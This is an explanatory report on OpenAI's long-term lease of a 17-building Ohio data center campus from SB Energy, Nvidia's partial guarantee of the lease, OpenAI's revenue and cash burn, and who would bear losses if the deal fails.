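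When the Ohio talks became public in June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described the lease as "sealing its pivot from building to renting compute". OpenAI's plans did change in this way, since the 2025 venture would have made it part-owner of a company building data centers. But OpenAI has always rented most of its computing, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes it as owning very little of the hardware it uses.

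OpenAI is taking on more responsibility in Ohio than at its existing sites. At Abilene, Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle bought the chips, and OpenAI pays for the computing. In Ohio, OpenAI leases the buildings directly and has to arrange the chips itself, though it may rent some from Nvidia. It avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin but has no such partner to raise the money for the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion, most of which OpenAI did not have to raise.

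Milam County may fall between the two. SoftBank was going to own the hardware there under plans announced in 2025, but OpenAI leased the site directly in January 2026, so that may have changed.

There is also some evidence for the opposite claim, that OpenAI is moving toward owning its infrastructure. On 5 November it promised to cover electricity and related costs at future US campuses that "it owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). That wording suggests OpenAI expects to own some campuses, but SB Energy will own and operate the one in Ohio. OpenAI's small stake in SB Energy does not give it title to the buildings.

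OpenAI does not seem committed to any one way of obtaining computing power. Two weeks before the signing, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company could "own, partner, or buy" depending on cost and what served customers best. The TensorWave agreement, which came three months after the Ohio lease, was for computing that another company supplies. The Ohio lease is best seen as one of several kinds of arrangement OpenAI uses, and it is unusually long.

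### Why OpenAI wants the capacity

OpenAI says it is leasing the campus to train its most advanced models and to serve growing demand for its products. It argues that the two reinforce each other, because better models attract more users, whose payments fund more computing. It trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. By July 2026, its models had more than one billion active users and two million business customers.

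Friar also reported that people send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up. Much of the work is shifting from answering questions to completing long tasks, which can take far more computing per request.

Efficiency gains could reduce the need for new buildings. Friar wrote that one of OpenAI's own models had helped cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent. The day before Friar's essay appeared, OpenAI lowered the price of one model by 80 percent. OpenAI argues that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. That has often been true so far, but demand would have to grow faster than efficiency for many years to fill the Ohio campus.

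The length of the lease also fits poorly with Friar's description of how OpenAI plans. Friar wrote that AI infrastructure takes years to plan while demand changes much faster, so OpenAI uses technical and commercial milestones to decide when projects advance. But it signed for all 17 Ohio buildings at once, with no known right to cancel if demand falls short.

### One large site or many small ones

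A single large site helps mainly with training. To train a large model, a company divides the work among many thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange results before they can continue. These exchanges are quicker and cheaper over short links within one campus than over links between distant cities. Epoch AI notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models.

Serving users requires much less coordination between chips than training a model does. A small group of chips can answer one person's request without waiting for the rest, so a company can spread that work over many sites. Sites closer to users can also respond slightly faster. If OpenAI used most of the Ohio campus to serve ChatGPT, it would gain little from having all the buildings in one place, apart from simpler management and a single set of negotiations over land and power.

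Size also makes failures more frequent. The first 4.25 IT-gigawatts would hold about 1.5 million Nvidia processors. If each failed once every five years on average, one would fail about every 105 seconds. A training run that stopped at each failure would barely progress, so engineers save the work regularly and design software that can continue without the broken part. OpenAI and Nvidia plan to publish a paper on how they handle failures at the campus, covering building design, component testing and software.

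It's unclear whether OpenAI would ever use all 17 buildings for one training run. The first buildings could be four years old when the last one opens, and they might contain an older generation of chips. OpenAI could instead train models in a few buildings at a time and serve users from the others.

Putting so much capacity in one place also exposes OpenAI to local problems. Cleanview reports that power and cooling failures took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter. A similar failure across the whole Ohio campus would remove far more capacity than OpenAI uses today. Separate buildings and power connections would reduce that risk, but every building would still depend on the same regional grid and landlord.

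### Can OpenAI afford it?

OpenAI is growing quickly but spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

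The next table combines two sets of forecasts. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are from early December. The figures for 2028 to 2030 are the five-year totals in a presentation OpenAI prepared in July, minus the 2026 and 2027 figures. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) puts the five-year cash burn at $278 billion, and *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) puts total revenue at about $840 billion.

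| Period | Revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027 | $105 billion | $40 billion |
| 2028 to 2030 | about $700 billion | about $193 billion |

On these figures, OpenAI would burn an average of $64 billion in cash a year from 2028 to 2030, when it has to equip the first Ohio buildings. OpenAI now expects to burn about 80 percent more in 2026 than it forecast in February, so the estimate for 2028 to 2030 may be out of date and the five-year total may have risen.

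Two months of flat revenue have made OpenAI less likely to meet its 2027 forecast. Its annualized revenue, which projects its recent sales over a full year, passed $40 billion by mid-August, roughly double the level at the end of 2025 (PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026)). It reached about $50 billion by late September but was no higher at the end of November, when results for the quarter were running nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). To meet the forecast, OpenAI would need to average more than twice that level over 2027. That remains possible, since its revenue has often jumped after a new model.

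OpenAI could manage the Ohio rent if its revenue forecasts were roughly right. At the estimated rate, it would owe about $10.6 billion a year for the buildings open at the end of 2030, or 3 percent of the $350 billion in revenue it forecasts for that year. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, the same rent would take more than a fifth of it, and rent on the full campus nearly 40 percent.

The chips are a much larger expense. At Nvidia's prices, equipping 1.8 gigawatts of IT capacity a year would cost $64 billion to $85 billion, about as much as OpenAI's projected annual cash burn for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI could spread the payments by borrowing or by renting the chips.

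OpenAI also raised the computing budget through 2030 that it gave investors, from about $600 billion in February to $750 billion in July, according to Rochefort (2026), in *OpenAI flambe*. The July presentation put computing and infrastructure together at $856 billion, though some of the increase from $750 billion may reflect a broader definition. It is unclear whether the presentation included Ohio, since OpenAI had not yet signed the lease. If OpenAI bought the Ohio chips outright, rent and equipment there would cost about $170 billion to $220 billion by the end of 2030, or a fifth to a quarter of the $856 billion.

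### Raising the money

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. SoftBank is paying its share in installments. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If most of that is cash, it could cover the expected losses through 2027 and part of 2028. The Financial Times estimated that the March money could run out as early as 2028, 鲍 reported. The first Ohio rent is also due in 2028.

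New investors have become harder for OpenAI to find. In late September it was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. The $20 billion would cover only half of its expected cash burn in 2027.

A stock market listing could raise much more. OpenAI had planned to go public in the autumn of 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled that out in September, saying the company first needed to adjust to a new level of AI capability and the accompanying safety requirements. Some investors reportedly said another reason was doubt about how the market would value a company with such large losses. OpenAI may list in 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward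 AI improves.

OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it would pay high interest because it still has no credit rating.

### Zero debt on paper

As recently as 31 March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, The Information reported in June after reviewing the company's financial statements.

The Ohio leases could not appear there because OpenAI signed them in August. They would not have appeared even if it had signed in January, because under US accounting rules a tenant records a lease as a liability when the landlord makes the property available, not when it signs. For example, OpenAI had announced its Milam County lease by 31 March, but the first building was not finished. Companies normally describe large leases that have not started in the notes to their accounts, so a reader who checks only the totals will miss them.

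Under many cloud contracts, the supplier decides which machines to use. Accountants usually treat such a contract as a service rather than a lease, so the customer records the cost as it uses the computing capacity instead of recording a lease liability up front. OpenAI can therefore owe hundreds of billions of dollars in future payments while reporting almost no debt.

The Ohio leases will start to change that in 2028. At the estimated rent, OpenAI would owe about $1.15 billion a year for an average building. At an assumed discount rate of 8 percent, 20 years of those payments have a present value of about $11 billion. A single building would add about 15 times the lease liabilities that OpenAI reported for the whole company in March. Credit agencies generally treat such liabilities much like debt, so each new building could make it harder for OpenAI to earn the rating that would release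 Nvidia from its guarantee.

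## Whether the deal is circular financing, and who bears the loss

In circular financing, a supplier's money or credit helps a customer buy the supplier's products. The Ohio deal fits that description because SB Energy would struggle to borrow for the first half of the campus without Nvidia's guarantee, and OpenAI is to fill those buildings with Nvidia's chips.

A circular deal can still be sound. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and they lose money on this only if too many buyers fail to repay. The risk in the Ohio deal depends on how much of the money comes from Nvidia and on who would bear the loss if OpenAI stopped paying.

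### The links among the four companies

| Company | Owns shares in | Pays | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI; SB Energy, once it receives the shares it has paid for | Nothing toward OpenAI's leases unless OpenAI defaults | Part of OpenAI's obligations on nine buildings |
| OpenAI | SB Energy, with warrants for more | SB Energy for rent; Nvidia for chips | Its tenant companies' leases; repayment of anything Nvidia pays out |
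| SoftBank | SB Energy (majority); OpenAI | Installments on its OpenAI shares | Nothing announced for the campus |
| SB Energy | None of the others | Its builders and lenders | None of the others' debts |

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI by July 2026, according to Quartz. If it invested at the March valuation of $852 billion, it owns about 3.5 percent of the company. That stake would be worth about $44 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in early December.

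Nvidia expects to sell OpenAI about $600 billion of computing through 2030. The $30 billion in cash from Nvidia would pay for 5 percent of that.

Nvidia's credit matters much more. Hong reported that Nvidia told investors each gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total, which comes to $213 billion to $255 billion for the guaranteed half of the campus. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion, or 41 to 49 percent of that total, although it does not cover the chips.

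SoftBank's position is circular too. It is paying for its OpenAI shares in installments, and OpenAI is to pay rent to SoftBank's subsidiary, SB Energy. Some of SoftBank's money could therefore come back to it as rent, though SB Energy will owe much of that rent to lenders.

### The critics' case

Critics argue that Nvidia is creating some of the demand for its own chips. Without the guarantee, OpenAI would probably have had less data center space and bought fewer chips, at least for a few years. If AI companies cannot earn enough from outside customers to justify this spending, part of Nvidia's revenue depends on Nvidia's own willingness to take risks. Investors who treat that revenue as proof of demand would overestimate the market.

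A guarantee also makes a supplier's results look better than a discount would, because a discount lowers revenue immediately, whereas a guarantee may cost nothing for years and then a great deal. If the Ohio guarantee had an expected cost of $10 billion, it would be like a discount of 5 to 7 percent on the first set of chips for those buildings. Nvidia could easily afford a discount of that size, given its margins, but the guarantee is riskier because Nvidia would either pay nothing or pay tens of billions of dollars at a bad time.

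The timing is the more serious problem. OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI computing falls, which is also when the buildings would be worth least. Bankers call this "wrong-way risk". Nvidia would have to pay on the guarantee while its sales were falling and its shares in OpenAI were losing value. In the late 1990s, Lucent, Nortel and other telephone equipment makers lent heavily to their customers, and they lost money this way when many of those customers failed.

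Nvidia has also tied more of its wealth to the same boom. It bought $58.1 billion of AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). An analyst quoted in the article said Nvidia was "double exposed" if the boom slowed. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or 17 percent, of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the six months to 26 July, and a slump could turn those gains into losses.

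Some of the other evidence against Nvidia is weaker. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argued on his blog that Nvidia had extended its payment terms to fund buyers other than the largest cloud companies, noting that its customers were taking 60 days to pay on average, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion (Tunguz, 2026). But Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that it offers longer terms on purchases by investment-grade customers, a group that does not include OpenAI. Tunguz also counted $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings. Nearly half of that is money Nvidia has promised to its own suppliers, which is a risk but not credit to customers.

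### Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the charge on the day of the signing. "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease," he wrote on X, according to Axios.

OpenAI is supposed to pay for the lease, and Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults. But critics argue that OpenAI could not have secured the site on its own credit, and Huang gave the same reason for the guarantee in Nvidia's essay on the deal. OpenAI also spends more than it earns, so its investors, including Nvidia, currently help pay its bills.

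Huang says another company could use the site if OpenAI leaves. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, made a similar argument in August, when she called the company's platform "fungible and durable", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all approached the US commerce secretary about the site by July, which gives the argument some support. But they did so during a boom, so their interest is a poor guide to what they would pay in a slump.

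Huang also compares securing sites with securing chip supplies, which Nvidia reserves years ahead. Both are bets on future demand for its products, but supplies are more flexible because Nvidia can put memory meant for OpenAI's servers into Microsoft's, whereas the buildings are fixed in Pike County. Nearly all of Nvidia's supply commitments also fall due by January 2029, but the guarantees could last into the 2050s if the last of the nine buildings opens late.

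The critics are right that the deal is circular. Huang's better argument is that the guarantee would cost Nvidia little in most circumstances. The cost would be small in three of the four cases below.

### Who would lose in four cases

In the first two columns, OpenAI fails in early 2031, when all nine guaranteed buildings are open and Nvidia's exposure is about $100 billion. These rough estimates use the construction costs and rents estimated earlier and assume that lenders finance 80 percent of each building.

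| Who | OpenAI fails, demand stays strong | Demand falls across the industry | Construction runs years late | OpenAI earns a good credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investors | Lose most or all of their money | Lose most or all of their money | Lose some growth | Gain |
| SB Energy's shareholders | Lose some rent | Lose most of their money | Could lose everything | Take on more risk |
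| Lenders | Lose little | Lose heavily on buildings without a guarantee | Could lose heavily | Lose Nvidia's protection |
| Nvidia | Up to $30 billion on its OpenAI shares, plus up to $10 billion for a year's rent | Roughly $80 billion to $110 billion, plus lost sales | Some sales, for a time; nothing on the guarantee | Nothing |
| US and Japanese governments | Little | Japan could lose part of its $33.3 billion; the US loses expected profit | Lose income if the plants are late | Little changes |
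| Ratepayers | Little | Could pay for part of the power lines | Could pay for part of the power lines | Slightly safer |

### OpenAI fails but demand stays strong

OpenAI could fail because competitors take its customers or because it runs out of money before becoming profitable. Those competitors would still need computing capacity, and a finished campus with a power supply would save them years of construction.

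Nvidia could take over the leases and pass them on to new tenants. If that took a year, Nvidia would pay about $10 billion in rent. It would probably owe nothing for lost value. It would lose much more on its OpenAI shares, but it could sell chips to the new tenants.

SB Energy and its lenders would lose little, and new tenants might pay a higher rent. The power plants would still have customers, so the governments and ratepayers would hardly be affected. Huang's argument is strong in this case. Few companies could fill 4.25 gigawatts alone, so the main doubt is whether several would want to share one campus.

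### Demand falls across the industry

Here the critics are right, because potential replacement tenants would have spare capacity of their own.

Nvidia would owe about $50 billion if the nine buildings sold for half their guaranteed value, and about $75 billion if they sold for a quarter. If it also lost its investments of $30 billion in OpenAI and $3 billion in SB Energy, its total loss would be $83 billion to $108 billion. That is four to five months of profit at the rate Nvidia earned in the October quarter, but its profit would have dropped by then.

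Lost sales could hurt Nvidia even more. Kress predicted in August that AI labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter is equivalent to about $463 billion a year, and a quarter of that is about $116 billion. At a gross margin of 75 percent, losing those sales would cost Nvidia about $87 billion a year in gross profit, more than the one-time loss on the guarantee in the worse of the two examples. Nvidia would face much of this risk even without the guarantee.

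Lenders to the guaranteed buildings would probably get their money back as long as Nvidia could pay. But if a finished building without a guarantee sold for half its cost of about $9.3 billion, its lenders would lose about $2.8 billion and its owners would lose their entire $1.9 billion investment. Lenders may therefore refuse to finance the other eight buildings without a guarantor.

SB Energy's shares would lose most of their value, and SoftBank would lose money both as SB Energy's majority owner and as an investor in OpenAI.

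Among the governments, Japan would have more to lose, assuming it funds the power plants as planned. The plants could sell electricity to the grid, but other data centers would also be using less, so prices would probably be low. If the plants earned half of the $5.3 billion a year they would need to repay Japan in 20 years, Japan and the United States would each receive about $1.3 billion a year, although the United States would not have lent any of the money. At an interest rate of 5 percent, Japan's share would not cover the interest on its $33.3 billion.

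Ratepayers could gain from cheaper electricity. But if SB Energy went bankrupt, AEP Ohio might ask them to pay for power lines that SB Energy no longer needed, despite Ohio's rules for data centers.

### Construction runs years late

A long delay in getting electricity would be worst for SB Energy and its lenders. Seven of the nine guaranteed buildings depend on the new power plants and lines. If SB Energy finished those seven on time but had to wait two years for electricity, it would owe about $7 billion in interest at 7 percent. That is more than half of the $13 billion its owners would have put into the buildings.

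If OpenAI canceled leases because SB Energy had missed its milestones, the lenders would lose both their tenant and their guarantor. They would have a similar problem if OpenAI went bankrupt during construction, because the guarantees would not yet have taken effect. Nvidia would therefore owe nothing under the guarantees if OpenAI went bankrupt in 2027, even though OpenAI had signed all 17 leases.

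Nvidia would have to wait for its Ohio sales, but it could sell many of those chips to other customers if demand stayed strong. OpenAI would owe no rent on the delayed buildings, though its investors would suffer if a shortage of computing power slowed its growth.

The effect on the governments and ratepayers depends on whether the power plants or the data centers are late. If the plants were ready first, they could sell power to a region that is expected to run short of it. If the plants were late, Japan's money would earn nothing in the meantime. SB Energy might also have to start paying AEP Ohio for electricity service before it collected rent, and ratepayers could have to pay part of the bill if SB Energy went bankrupt.

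### OpenAI earns a good credit rating

Nvidia would prefer this outcome. Its guarantees would end, it would probably keep its exclusivity, and its OpenAI shares would presumably be worth more. OpenAI's investors would also benefit, because the company could borrow more cheaply. The Next Web's description of the guarantee as "a bridge, not a subsidy" would be accurate in this case.

Nobody would lose money immediately, but SB Energy and its lenders would have to rely on OpenAI alone for the rest of the leases, perhaps even if OpenAI later lost the rating. Lenders know the guarantee may end this way, so they will probably charge a higher interest rate than if Nvidia backed the loan for the full 20 years. One extra percentage point on the loans for nine buildings would cost SB Energy about $670 million a year.

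Ratepayers would be slightly safer because SB Energy's main source of income would be more reliable. Little would change for the two governments.

### How investors reacted

Nvidia's shares fell about 5 percent in July after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company might guarantee $250 billion. Hong puts the fall at about 4.5 percent during the trading day.

The fall of 4.5 to 5 percent erased roughly $230 billion to $250 billion of Nvidia's market value, about as much as the whole guarantee under discussion. This estimate uses a market value of about $5 trillion, which is implied by the average of about $210 a share that Nvidia paid to buy back its stock in the three months to 26 July. Investors are very unlikely to have expected Nvidia to pay the full guarantee. They may have taken it as a sign that demand for chips was weaker than it looked, or other news may have added to the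 fall.

The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt through credit default swaps, which pay out if the company defaults, also rose. The Next Web reported that it reached a record in July because of worries about circular financing, but did not give the price. Investors had become more worried, though they did not necessarily expect a default. In June, Nvidia had borrowed $25 billion at effective interest rates of about 4.4 to 5.7 percent.

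Nvidia's shares did not recover immediately after it cut the guarantee. They fell for seven trading days in a row up to Monday 24 August, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). That run began on 14 August, when the Journal reported the cut, and included the day of the signing. The shares then rose 4.4 percent in after-hours trading on 26 August, when Nvidia announced its results and forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the next quarter. Investors apparently cared more about sales than about the guarantee that evening.

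Nvidia beat that forecast in November, but its total commitments to suppliers and customers were still growing and reached $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Its purchases of other companies' shares seem to have slowed, however. It spent $42.4 billion on them in the first half of its fiscal year, an average of $21.2 billion a quarter, and about $15.7 billion in the October quarter, based on its nine-month total.

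### Similar guarantees

Nvidia was already guaranteeing data center leases before the Ohio deal. In July 2026 it could have owed up to $3.5 billion, one-thirtieth of the Ohio cap, if certain AI cloud companies defaulted. Those guarantees last five to seven years, and the cloud companies had set aside $712 million, about 20 percent of the maximum, to cover part of any loss. The Ohio guarantees can last 20 years, and the size of OpenAI's security deposit is not public.

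Another of Nvidia's arrangements is more circular than the Ohio deal. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum amount of a cloud company's computing capacity, which reassures the company's banks, and takes a share of the rental revenue above that level. The cloud company buys Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could end up paying to use its own products. By July, Nvidia had made $36 billion of these commitments, usually for six years, though it owes less as other customers rent the capacity. Kress said that banks still judge each deal for themselves and that "we're not making loans". She also said Nvidia is "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

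Nvidia's August plan to raise more than $500 billion with six finance firms relies more on other people's money. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR are to decide for themselves which projects to finance. The agreements are memorandums of understanding that still need final contracts, according to the joint announcement Brookfield published. Nvidia may also guarantee part of the value of some projects. If it guaranteed a tenth of the $500 billion, it would take on another $50 billion of risk.

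A regulatory decision could help these firms pass the risk to other investors. Companies that package loans into securities must normally keep some of the risk, but staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in July that the rule does not apply to certain data center debt, Hong reported. A firm that can sell all of the debt has less reason to check whether the tenant will pay.

Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July, according to The Next Web. Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so the objection about circular financing applies there too. But Google runs large data centers for its own products and could use a building that Anthropic abandoned, while Nvidia would need to find another company to fill most of the space in Ohio if OpenAI left.
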